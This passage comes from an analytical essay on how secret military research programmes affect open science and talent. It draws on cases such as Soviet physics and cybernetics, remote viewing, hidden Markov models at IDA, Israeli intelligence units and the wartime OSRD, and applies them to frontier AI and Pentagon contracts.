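It may be easier to imagine 1,000 such topics, 50 of which have a secret programme. Papers stop in 45 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950. So 45 of the 140 topics where papers stop have a programme, or about 32%. That is much higher than the 5% among all topics, but an outsider who inferred a programme from the silence would still be wrong about two times in three.

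Now suppose that companies do much of the research and withhold results from their competitors, so that papers stop in 60% of the topics without a programme. Papers then stop in 570 topics without a programme and the same 45 with one. The probability that a topic has a programme if its papers stop is now only 45 in 615, or about 7%, slightly above the outsider's initial estimate.

A frontier AI company has an obvious commercial reason to stop describing how it trains its models, so an outsider who attributes its silence to a military programme will usually be wrong. Silence is stronger evidence of a secret programme when it comes from people who gain nothing by it, for example if university researchers in several countries who normally publish everything all stopped publishing on one technique in the same year.

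An outsider can also count the same clue many times. In the second case, silence multiplies the odds of a programme by 1.5. If ten researchers at one company are quiet, a single company policy could have silenced them all, so their silences may not be independent clues. An outsider who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and arrive at a probability of about 75%.

Even if the outsider is right about the programme, the idea may not work. States fund ideas that are unlikely to succeed, and sometimes they fund an idea mainly because they think a rival is pursuing it. Heisenberg, who worked on the German uranium project, wrote after the war that German officials had taken more interest in nuclear physics when they heard that the American military was funding it. Plokhy notes that the American government had not yet allocated money for a bomb, so if Heisenberg remembered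 correctly, the officials were responding to a false rumour.

### Did the bomb protect Soviet physics?

State backing can also protect a field from its opponents, and the usual example is Soviet physics. Shamberg (2001) recalls in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that in the early 1930s people considered nuclear physics a theoretical exercise with no use. Marxist philosophers also attacked modern physics, particularly relativity and quantum mechanics, which they accused of idealism, the error of putting mind before matter.

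The attacks resumed after the war. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, won a public victory over the geneticists with Stalin's support. Critics of modern physics hoped for a similar victory at a national conference planned for March 1949, but the authorities cancelled it shortly before it was due to open. In a famous story that Holloway retells, Beria asked Kurchatov whether physicists could do without relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov replied that they would then have to do without the bomb as well. Beria went to Stalin, who said he could always shoot the physicists later and decided to leave them in peace.

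Historians who have since worked in the archives, among them Alexei Kojevnikov and Ethan Pollock, are more cautious about the bomb's role. The story rests on recollections that passed through several people. The organisers' months of quarrelling over what the conference should conclude may have been reason enough to call it off. Physics had also survived the attacks of the 1930s, when there was no bomb project to protect it. The reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books attributes this to courageous physicists such as Ioffe, Yakov Frenkel and Igor Tamm, and to the lack of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko in their field. But the reviewer thinks the leadership suppressed the postwar attack because it needed the physicists for weapons.

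There is better evidence that the bomb protected individuals. When Stalin had the Kremlin's leading doctors arrested in 1952, antisemitism worsened across the country, but the regime spared the Jewish physicists it needed for the bomb. The physicist Lev Landau joked that the atom bomb had proved to be a defensive weapon for the first time. This protection depended on the bomb working, as Stalin and Beria had a list of the project's scientific leaders to arrest if the tests failed.

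Beria could shelter scientists who used quantum mechanics because he needed them, whether or not he believed in the theory. A patron can do this without changing anyone's opinion of the scientists' theories. The shelter also didn't make Soviet science more open. Bukharin and Karpyuk, in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, find that ideological pressure on the Academy of Sciences increased from 1947, while officials imposed secrecy on every branch of research. Many scientists opposed this but had to hide their opposition.

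The Nazis treated theoretical physics similarly. Physicists who supported them condemned it as "Jewish physics", and the SS investigated Heisenberg for teaching it. After war broke out, the army put Heisenberg to work on uranium. But Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had cleared him in 1938, before fission was discovered, so a bomb project cannot explain that decision.

### How military specialists rescued cybernetics

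Soviet cybernetics is a clearer example of secret work making a field respectable, because people who did such work defended the field in public. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced it as a reactionary pseudoscience.

The historian Slava Gerovitch describes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) how the Soviet military paid for computers to do calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles while the press was attacking cybernetics. The specialists who built and used these computers avoided trouble by describing them as calculating machines and leaving out Wiener's comparisons with the brain. One of them, a military engineer called Anatoly Kitov, found Wiener's book, which most scientists could not get, in the restricted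 library of a secret computer design bureau and decided that the critics were wrong.

Kitov found two allies in Alexei Lyapunov, a mathematician who worked on programming, and Sergei Sobolev, a much more eminent mathematician who had been one of Kurchatov's deputies on the bomb project. In 1955 the three published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in *Voprosy filosofii*, the country's leading philosophy journal, which had printed an attack on the field two years earlier. They presented cybernetics as a general theory of information, computing machines and automatic control, and criticised philosophers for rejecting it without understanding it.

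Cybernetics quickly gained official support after that. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who had been a deputy defence minister. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme included cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

Stalin had died in 1953, and Soviet intellectual life was becoming freer anyway, so military backing was not the only cause. Genetics gives a rough comparison. It had also suffered under Stalin, but it did not fully recover until Lysenko fell from power in the mid-1960s, about ten years after the article on cybernetics. This suggests that the general thaw was not enough to rescue a field and that military usefulness helped. The comparison is imperfect, because Lysenko still had Nikita Khrushchev's support and cybernetics had no enemy of that rank. (Soviet molecular biology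 later gained from a secret weapons programme of its own.)

Secrecy contributed little to this success. Kitov got the book from a restricted library, and secret work gave him and his co-authors authority and some safety. But they persuaded other scientists with a public article about a theory that readers could examine for themselves.

### Why secret money did not establish remote viewing

For more than twenty years, American intelligence agencies paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant or hidden place by psychic means. The work began in 1972, when the CIA hired Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, two physicists at the Stanford Research Institute. The agency was partly motivated by fear that the Soviet Union was investing in psychic research. This was another example of an attention hazard, with one state taking up an idea because it thought its rival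 had. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army later continued the programme, which was eventually called Star Gate and cost about $20 million in total.

Some of the research was public. Targ and Puthoff published some of their experiments in *Nature* in 1974, with an editorial describing the referees' serious reservations. Most scientists remained unconvinced.

In 1995 the CIA asked the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, to evaluate the programme. It recruited two experts who were known to disagree, the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman. In a typical experiment, a viewer described a hidden picture, and a judge then ranked several pictures by how well they fitted the description. Both agreed that the correct picture had ranked near the top more often than chance would explain. Utts concluded that psychic functioning was real. Hyman argued that a statistical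 effect is not evidence of psychic powers until researchers have ruled out flaws in the method and other laboratories have reproduced it. He was particularly worried that the programme's own director had judged the matches in the recent experiments.

The evaluators also found that the remote viewers' reports were too vague to act on and had never guided an intelligence operation. The CIA closed the programme and made its existence public that year.

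Hyman thought secrecy had hurt the research because other scientists could not criticise the experiments or try to repeat them. That is a fair point, although parapsychologists working openly elsewhere had not convinced their colleagues either. Two decades of government support did not make remote viewing an accepted subject in psychology or physics, but it did impress some of the public. Former military viewers later wrote books and sold courses, and their government service was a large part of the appeal.

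### What state backing can and cannot change

Cybernetics and remote viewing both had military funding, but they were disreputable for different reasons. Soviet philosophers had rejected cybernetics on political grounds, and men with military standing could make it politically safe. Scientists doubted remote viewing because nobody could produce it reliably. An intelligence agency can't remove that objection by paying for more experiments, especially if it keeps most of them secret.

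Military computers also worked, and any engineer could see that the theory was related to machines people needed. The American remote viewers had nothing comparable to show, even to their customers, the intelligence officers. The Soviet physicists' case falls between these two. Their theories had long met the standards of physicists everywhere, so a bomb could protect them from the philosophers without having to prove the theories to other physicists.

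These few cases suggest that a secret programme can make a research direction respectable when the main obstacle is political or social and someone from the programme can eventually argue for that direction publicly.

There is no good evidence yet that secret military work has made any direction in AI research respectable. Most AI research does not need that help, since it was well funded and popular before the Pentagon signed its contracts with frontier companies in July 2025. Those contracts were for agentic workflows, which the companies were already selling to other customers, so researchers can have learned little from the Pentagon's interest about whether agents were worth studying.

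The closest example is an open programme on explainable AI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The number of papers using the phrase "explainable AI" rose steeply in the same period. But DARPA also paid for research, and the spread of neural networks that nobody could interpret gave researchers their own reasons to work on explanation. DARPA's backing may have made the topic more respectable, but counting papers doesn't show how much of the rise was due to that.

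A better test would use a case in which outsiders learned of a state's interest in a technique but got no money and no results. The documents The Intercept obtained are a possible source. Researchers could choose a technique that the documents show the Pentagon wanted and that had previously attracted little attention. They could then check whether papers on it increased faster than papers on similar techniques the documents do not mention. If the new papers also cited the Pentagon's interest as a reason for the work, that would strengthen the case that this interest had made the technique respectable.

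Legitimation could matter more for work that people find morally doubtful, such as autonomous weapons or models that rarely refuse an order. Government demand may make such work seem normal, and several companies have now accepted military contracts on "lawful use" terms. But they also had commercial reasons to do so, and signing a contract does not necessarily change their staff's minds. Some OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court even though their own employers were supplying the Pentagon.

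## Does secret work take talent from open research or supply it?

A secret programme can change a field simply by hiring its researchers. Someone who takes a classified job usually publishes much less, and if they came from a university, its students lose a teacher. Other people avoid a field altogether because of its military ties. But secret programmes also train people, some of whom later use what they learned in civilian work.

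### What happens when researchers are scarce

It takes years to train a physicist, so a government that suddenly wants more physics research has to compete for existing physicists. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that federal research spending in the United States raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP column about the study, adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get the same raises. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the raises, because a general boom in engineering should have helped those engineers too.

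Most research spending goes on salaries, so higher pay uses up part of any budget increase. Suppose a defence agency raises its research budget by 10% and pay in the field rises by 4% as a result. If the whole budget goes on pay, the agency can buy only about 6% more research work (1.10 / 1.04 ≈ 1.06). Goolsbee thinks conventional estimates of the effectiveness of government research spending may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in pay.

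Employers that got no extra money must also pay the higher wages. Suppose the agency and a private company could each afford 100 researchers before wages rose, and the company's budget stays the same. The agency can now afford about 106 and the company about 96. In effect, four of the agency's six extra researchers have come from the company, and only two are new to the field.

This is good evidence that government research takes talent from other employers, but Goolsbee did not separate secret research from open research, and he was writing about private companies. A university with a fixed budget would have the same problem, but the study doesn't show how many academics left or how many papers they would have written.

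Secrecy probably makes recruitment more expensive still. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, cites research showing that industry jobs that allow scientists to publish attract them at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. On that estimate, a researcher who would take $160,000 for a job that allows publication would want $200,000, or 25% more, for one that doesn't. A secret programme must either pay this premium or offer something else, such as unusual data or equipment, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

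### The boom and bust in American physics

Over a longer period, higher pay and more funding can attract students, so the number of researchers grows. American physics after the Second World War is an extreme example. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculates that the annual number of new physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, compared with every 18 years at the pace of the 1930s. The armed forces paid for 96% of academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to a lecture by Kaiser (2020), *Cold War Classroom*.

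Returning veterans filled every department, so military money was not the only cause of the growth, but American physics grew nearly twice as fast as chemistry. British physics also grew quickly just after the war, but in the decade after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, it grew no faster than other subjects in Britain. The Soviet pattern most resembled America's, which fits the idea that competition between the superpowers drove much of the growth.

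Some of that competition rested on a misunderstanding. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt and Alexander Korol, two Russian émigrés working at research centres that the CIA secretly funded, wrote long reports on Soviet technical education. Both warned readers against simple comparisons, partly because many Soviet students took their degrees by post. But DeWitt's tables seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States, and officials and newspapers repeated the ratio without the warnings. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. In physics, the same tables showed the United States producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

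After Sputnik, physicists and politicians used the supposed gap with the Soviet Union in trained scientists to win support for the National Defense Education Act of 1958. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the country was producing only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

The number of physics doctorates awarded each year peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while the number across all subjects fell by 8%. Pentagon auditors had begun to doubt that basic research on campus was worth the money, the government had stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and federal budgets for defence and education shrank. In 1971, 1,053 physicists looking for work registered with the American Institute of Physics, which had 53 jobs to offer them. Kaiser compares the whole episode to a speculative bubble.

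The lack of money and jobs probably deterred more students from physics than its connection with the Vietnam War did. Some students may have avoided the subject because of the war, since protesters often targeted physics buildings. But history doctorates fell too, by 39% from their peak, and few students are likely to have avoided history for that reason.

Kaiser's figures mostly cover openly funded training and don't show how many graduates went into weapons laboratories. But 24,000 people earned physics doctorates in the United States between 1945 and 1975, far more than the prewar pace would have produced. Military money therefore probably brought many more people into open physics than secret laboratories took out of it, at least until the money ran short.

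### How hidden Markov models reached speech recognition

Hidden Markov models, which dominated speech recognition from about 1990 until neural networks replaced them, owe a lot to a secret institute. These models treat a sequence of observations as the output of a hidden process that moves by chance from one state to another. In speech recognition, the observations are measurements of the audio and the hidden states correspond to parts of sounds. To use one, an engineer needs to know how likely the process is to move from any given state to any other, which is hard to work out when the states are hidden.

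Lloyd Welch found a way to do this in 1963. He worked in Princeton for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit whose mathematicians did codebreaking research for the National Security Agency. His colleague Jack Ferguson explained the method in an email interview, *A conversation with John (Jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). It starts with guessed probabilities, which can be random. Using these and the observed data, a computer estimates how often the process moved between each pair of states. It then calculates a new probability of moving from state i to state j:

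new probability = expected moves from i to j / expected moves out of i

For example, if the computer estimates that the process left state A 40 times and went to state B 10 of those times, the new probability of moving from A to B is 0.25. It then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. Welch had only an intuitive argument that this would work. Leonard Baum, another IDA mathematician, spent about two years looking for a proof, and he and his colleagues eventually showed that no round makes the model fit the data worse.

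The main secret was what IDA used the method for. Ferguson says that Welch devised it for "a particular problem" and that he and Baum then applied it to a different one, but Ferguson doesn't identify either problem. Government censors had to approve every paper, and a lot of work on extending the method was never published. Statisticians elsewhere published a more general method in 1977, and Ferguson says IDA had already done much work in that direction. Baum's group did publish its central mathematics in open journals between 1966 and 1970, and one of the papers applied it to ecology.

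The Soviet engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already published part of the method, the calculations for a model whose probabilities are known, although Welch had not seen his paper. Welch added a way to learn the probabilities from data.

Welch moved to the University of Southern California in 1964, largely because his wife preferred California, and became a distinguished open researcher in information theory. James Baker contributed more to speech recognition. He worked at IDA from 1963 to 1972, according to the Saras Institute, which collects the history of speech technology. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University, where he built a speech recogniser called Dragon, and moved to IBM in 1974. In 1982 he co-founded Dragon Systems, which later sold the first general-purpose dictation software.

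It is unclear how much Baker's time at IDA mattered. Rabiner, a speech researcher from Bell Labs, says in his memoir *First-Hand* that Baker got the idea from reading Baum's papers. Janet Baker, his wife and business partner, wrote in Speech Technology magazine that he used techniques he had learned at IDA. She was much closer to the events, and he would have had plenty of opportunity to learn the techniques in nine years there. He could also have read the papers.

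Speech researchers might have arrived at these models without him. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that his group at IBM began work on speech in 1972 and treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, a standard problem in information theory. Janet Baker agrees that IBM developed its version independently. IBM then hired both Bakers before they had finished their doctorates. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best recogniser to come out of a research project that ARPA (now DARPA) was funding, so openly funded military research also helped advance the idea.

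Even so, most speech researchers outside IBM and Carnegie Mellon did not use the models in the 1970s. According to Rabiner, the breakthrough came in 1980, when IDA got special permission to invite selected outsiders to a series of lectures by Ferguson and his colleagues. Three people from Bell Labs attended, and two of them then gave lectures at Bell Labs that drew Rabiner into the work. Bell Labs researchers improved the models and published their work, and in 1989 Rabiner wrote a tutorial that made the models easy to use. The central mathematics had been in print for ten years before the IDA lectures, but other researchers also needed someone to show them how to apply it.

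Not all of IDA's former staff went into open research. Baum, for example, later used mathematical models to trade currencies, a business in which firms keep successful methods secret.

### Training and selection in Israel's intelligence units

Israel moves people out of secret work much faster, because most are conscripts who join at about 18 and leave a few years later. Unit 8200, the largest unit in the Israeli army, intercepts communications. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2014 that the unit is widely credited with producing a disproportionate share of the country's technology executives and founders, including those behind the security company Check Point. Complete figures are hard to compile because veterans do not always disclose where they served.

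About 100 people who served between 2003 and 2010 in Unit 81, which develops technology for military intelligence, later founded 50 companies, according to Calcalist's *Unit 81*. Many of the unit's officers come from Talpiot, a programme in which recruits take a science degree and then work in defence research. Globes' *Study* reports that about 25% of Talpiot's graduates became entrepreneurs and about 3% founded a company worth more than $1 billion, five times the share for Stanford University's MBA programme.

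These numbers don't show that military training produced the founders. Talpiot selects a few of the country's most able teenagers, many of whom would have done well anyway. Family background may also help. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Recruits From High Socio-Economic Tiers Likelier to Join Combat, Tech Units* (2022) gives army figures showing that the better-off tiers make up about 40% of Israeli society but 55% of those who serve.

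A fairer comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed selection. If, for example, 25% of graduates and 20% of these applicants started companies, the programme's contribution would be about five percentage points. The army has the selection scores and could do this calculation, but there seems to be no public study of this kind for Unit 8200.

Asali's *Compulsory Military Service and Future Earnings* is a somewhat better study, though it covers ordinary service. Israel conscripts Druze men but not most other Arab citizens, and Asali uses this difference as a natural experiment. He finds that service raised Druze men's wages by 23%, and that gains in skill do not explain the increase. In a discussion paper on the same research, he suggests that the contacts the men made are the most likely explanation. The two groups may differ in other ways, and the study is not about intelligence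 units, where recruits get far more technical training. In *Military Capital in the Israeli Hi-Tech Industry*, Swed and Butler (2013) allow for both skills and contacts, because their term "military capital" includes training as well as social ties and shared codes of behaviour.

The whole industry gains skilled workers if military service helps veterans mainly through training. If it helps them mainly through contacts, some of their success comes at other people's expense, because a manager who hires a friend from the army turns down someone else.

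Founders may also take specific ideas with them. In a popular story, which Calcalist's *Israel's elite military units built a tech powerhouse* calls "near-mythical", Gil Shwed left a Unit 8200 base in the mid-1990s with the foundations of Check Point's firewall on a floppy disk. The Israeli state is now considering a proposal to claim a share from founders with intelligence backgrounds. Nearly all this evidence is about companies, so it is of little use in judging whether the units' veterans contribute to research that anyone can read.

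### Who is willing and able to do secret AI work

Surveys suggest that AI researchers' objections to military work depend heavily on the task. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 American AI professionals in 2020. More than three-quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Interesting problems and access to unusual resources attracted them, while the most common reason for reluctance was discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the work. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on combat projects.

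Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and reported in 2021 that the respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. A 2022 study by RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, found that about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

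All three surveys predate ChatGPT and the Pentagon's contracts with frontier companies, so they are a poor guide to opinion now. They also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. A few people have resigned over military work, but far more may never apply for it, and no employer keeps a record of them. People who avoid military projects may well do open research instead.

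Many researchers willing to do secret work cannot get a clearance. As a rule, only American citizens are eligible. An agency can give a foreign citizen with a rare skill limited access, but not to Top Secret information. Applicants also need an employer or agency to sponsor them.

This rule excludes a large part of the AI workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the strongest who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and only 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate how many are ineligible. Still, a secret American programme would recruit mostly citizens, which limits how much talent it could take from open research. A laboratory that accepted classified work would also have to keep many of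 its own staff out of it.

### Industry takes more people than the military

The government cannot compete with technology companies on pay. The standard federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, although some agencies can pay specialists more. According to Schneier on Security, Meta offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, which is more than 300 times the federal scale's maximum per year. That offer was exceptional, but ordinary salaries at the leading companies are also well above the top of the federal scale.

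Between 1982 and 1996, pay in the Pentagon's laboratories rose much less with skill than it did in the private sector, yet the quality of new staff and of those who stayed held steady. One explanation is that these scientists' skills were worth more in defence than anywhere else. This probably doesn't apply to people who can train large language models, because technology companies want that skill too.

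Industry now takes the most talent from academic AI research. Stanford University's *AI Index* reports that 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, and 20% into academia. In 2021, less than 1% went into government. The essay on Schneier's blog cites a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs. This suggests that universities are losing some of their most promising young researchers, though the ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how many people left.

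The figures for government understate the military's share, because a graduate who joins a defence contractor counts as having gone into industry. An OpenAI employee who gets a security clearance and works alongside military staff, as the company's February 2026 contract amendment allows, is also counted under industry. The Pentagon can therefore use researchers who left universities for commercial reasons, without recruiting them itself.

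Open research loses less when a secret project takes someone from a frontier company than when it takes them from a university. The company was probably already keeping much of their work from competitors, and they had few students. A university that loses its only specialist in, say, radar processing may have to stop teaching the subject. So even a small secret programme could damage open research in a narrow field where companies employ few people.

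The military can also borrow people part-time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI chief research officer then advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They were to keep their civilian jobs and advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. That is roughly three working weeks, so the arrangement takes little time from their companies and doesn't draw staff from universities. But they can't discuss anything classified they learn with their civilian colleagues.

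## Does defence money change how much open research is done, and on what?

Defence money could add to research outside military programmes or replace some of it. Economists say that public spending crowds in private research if companies spend more of their own money on research in response, and crowds it out if they spend less. Military funders may also change what researchers work on, even if the total amount of research stays the same. Most of the evidence on both points doesn't separate secret work from open work.

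### Why a simple comparison would mislead

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) finds that defence money increases private research spending. When a government pays for 10% more research in an industry, companies there spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. An earlier working paper (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) describes the two datasets in detail. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries, mostly rich ones, from 1987 to 2009. The other covers about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and records which of them received government research money.

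A correlation between government funding and private research is not enough to show the funding's effect. The funding will look less effective than it is if a government rescues struggling industries, because the money goes to companies that are already cutting their research. It will look more effective than it is if the government favours successful companies that were about to do more research anyway.

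Moretti and colleagues therefore needed changes in government funding that were unrelated to an industry's prospects. They used changes in defence budgets, which depend largely on wars, elections and terrorist attacks. For example, American defence research spending fell after the Cold War and rose after September 11, 2001. Japan started a surveillance satellite programme after North Korea tested missiles in the late 1990s.

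They predicted how much defence research money each industry would get by multiplying the country's defence research budget by the share that industry typically receives. Economists call a predictor like this an instrument. In an invented example, aerospace usually gets 40% of the money and textiles get 1%. If a war adds $1 billion to the budget, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. If aerospace companies then increase their own research spending more than textile companies do, the government's money is a likely reason.

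The method fails if wars also encourage private research in some other way. After September 11, for instance, aircraft makers may have done more research because they expected to sell more military planes. Moretti and colleagues found that military spending on equipment and wages did not predict private research, which makes this explanation less likely, though they say they cannot rule it out.

### How much private research follows

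In 2002 the US government paid for $4,306 million of the research done by American companies that make aerospace products and parts, and the companies paid for another $5,349 million themselves. A 10% increase in government funding would have been about $431 million. On the preferred estimate, the companies would then have increased their own spending by 5.18%, or about $277 million, which is 64 cents for each extra government dollar. If crowding out had been complete, they would have cut their own spending by $431 million and the industry would have done no more research than before.

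The estimate is imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from about 1% to 9%, so the companies might have added between about $60 million and $490 million. The return per dollar also varies a great deal between industries. Most industries get a much smaller share of their research money from the government than aerospace does, so for the average industry in the data, the same percentage equals $6 of private research for every government dollar.

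The effect on individual French firms is smaller. A firm that received 10% more government research money spent about 1.2% more of its own, or €0.85 for each extra euro from the government, and this estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the figure for whole industries may be higher because companies that receive no government money also respond. Some of the extra spending may have gone on higher pay, as Goolsbee found in the United States.

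Government funding in one country also raised private research spending in the same industry abroad. If the American government spent more on chemical research, for example, German chemical companies would tend to spend more on it too. Privately funded research abroad had no such effect, and in some comparisons seemed to discourage companies from doing their own. Moretti and colleagues think this may be because governments more often require publication or fund more basic research. But German companies might also spend more just to keep up with American rivals, even if they learned nothing from the American research.

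These data show who paid for the research, but not whether it was classified or whether the company was free to publish it. They also leave out research by universities and government laboratories. A company that spends an extra $277 million of its own money may keep all the results private. The study is therefore good evidence that defence money can increase the amount of research, but weak evidence that it increases open research.

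Secret government funding may stimulate less private research than open funding does. Government funding can help a company by paying for laboratories and training that are also useful for its civilian projects. But a company can't easily use a classified laboratory for civilian work, and its staff can't use classified methods in products sold to the public. Discoveries also spread more slowly to other companies if the people who made them can't discuss them. Secrecy would make little difference where government funding helps a company that can't borrow enough for research.

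These estimates are hard to apply to the companies that build frontier AI models. The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 were very small compared with Google's research budget, and Google was not short of money, so the contracts probably had almost no effect on its total research spending. Defence money is more likely to increase research in a university laboratory, where one grant may pay for several doctoral students.

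### The wartime research office

Over a longer period, military money can change which technologies a country develops. The best evidence comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of the American research effort in the Second World War. Before the war the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics distrusted public money because they thought it might restrict their freedom. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund military research. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into OSRD.

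OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The contracts included work on radar, the early stages of the atomic bomb and the mass production of penicillin. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the contracts from archives and matched them to patents. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran large radar laboratories. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work, which was 45.5% for communications in Middlesex. They then compared high-share and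 low-share clusters over the period 1930 to 1970.

Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the clusters that went on to get more OSRD money and those that got less. It surged during the war in the clusters with more money, dropped back when the war ended, and then grew for decades. Relative to prewar levels, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another (10% instead of 5%, say) had about 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters were by then producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex, patenting in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

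OSRD closed after the war, but the gap kept growing as other companies moved in, new ones started, and inventors cited their neighbours' patents more often. A county with many radar engineers was a good place to start an electronics company, and each new company made the county more attractive to the next. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions do not explain the growth, nor do patents by OSRD's contractors. The military continued to fund research in many of the same places, but Gross and Sampat found a similar effect in clusters that later received little government money.

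OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the places and fields it picked might have done well anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose projects for their use in the war, with little thought for civilian demand afterwards. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because it expected rockets to matter only in later wars. The similar trends before 1940 also support their argument, but they can't show whether electronics would have boomed after 1945 without OSRD.

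A comparison with Britain and France helps with that problem, because inventors there could also have taken up electronics. After the war, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50% more in the United States than in those two countries, relative to technologies it had not funded. General poverty in postwar Europe should have held back the other technologies too, so the war could explain the difference only if it had damaged European electronics in particular. The shift towards electronics and communications lasted until at least 1970, when the data end.

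Some of the growth in the successful clusters may have displaced growth in others. An earlier version of the paper, Gross and Sampat (2020), found that patenting declined after the war in clusters that received only a little OSRD money, possibly because inventive work moved to the heavily funded ones. All the benefits went to counties that were already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s.

Patents are an imperfect measure of open research. Anyone can read a published patent, but only the owner can freely use the invention, and many scientific discoveries never lead to a patent. The earlier version of the paper found no effect on the number of doctorates that local universities awarded, though the authors warn that their measure may have been too coarse to detect one. If the finding is right, OSRD did more for local industry than for local academic training.

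The main estimates combine secret and open contracts. The archives record each contract's security classification, so historians could compare the two kinds. They would need to account for subject, because the government was more likely to classify research on radar than on malaria drugs. They would also need to account for wartime patent secrecy, which delayed the publication of some inventions for years.

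### Did the military redirect American physics?

Historians were arguing about the direction of research long before economists tried to measure it. In his 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics", Paul Forman, a historian of physics at the Smithsonian Institution, argued that military patronage had pulled physics towards techniques and devices, and away from trying to understand nature at its most basic level. Physicists at the time tended to believe that they were using the military's money to do the physics they would have chosen anyway, but Forman thought they were deceiving themselves. He is also the source of the figures that Kaiser uses for the military's share of academic physics funding.

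Forman's main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Charles Townes and his students built the first maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, at Columbia University in 1954, in a laboratory that the armed services paid for. Townes had the idea in 1951 while chairing a committee for the Navy on how to produce shorter radio waves, which the military wanted for radar and communications. He published the work openly and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. If Forman is right about this case, the military influenced a field by paying for it and asking its leading scientists for advice, without keeping their results secret.

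The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that the military's role was enormous. Defence-related agencies were the main patrons of civilian science in America between 1945 and 1957, and the Korean War permanently raised government spending. But he disputed Forman's account of the effect on physics. Saying that the military diverted physics assumes that physics had a proper course, whereas Kevles thought that physics is simply what physicists do, and that they were doing a great deal of it. They also advised the government on weapons and strategy, so they helped to set the priorities they worked under.

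Forman and Kevles disagreed partly about facts and partly about values. Whether American physicists would have worked on different problems if a civilian agency had paid them is a factual question, but whether that would have been better physics depends on what physics is for. Kevles's objection is a good answer to the claim that the military corrupted physics, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that the military changed how much of each kind of physics people did. The more modest claim does not assume that physics had a proper course.

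The modest claim is also hard to test within physics, because the military paid for nearly all academic physics in America and there was hardly any civilian-funded work to compare with. The military also paid for some physics with no obvious military use, such as the search for new particles with large accelerators. This counts somewhat against Forman, although the military may have been paying partly to keep skilled physicists available for the next war.

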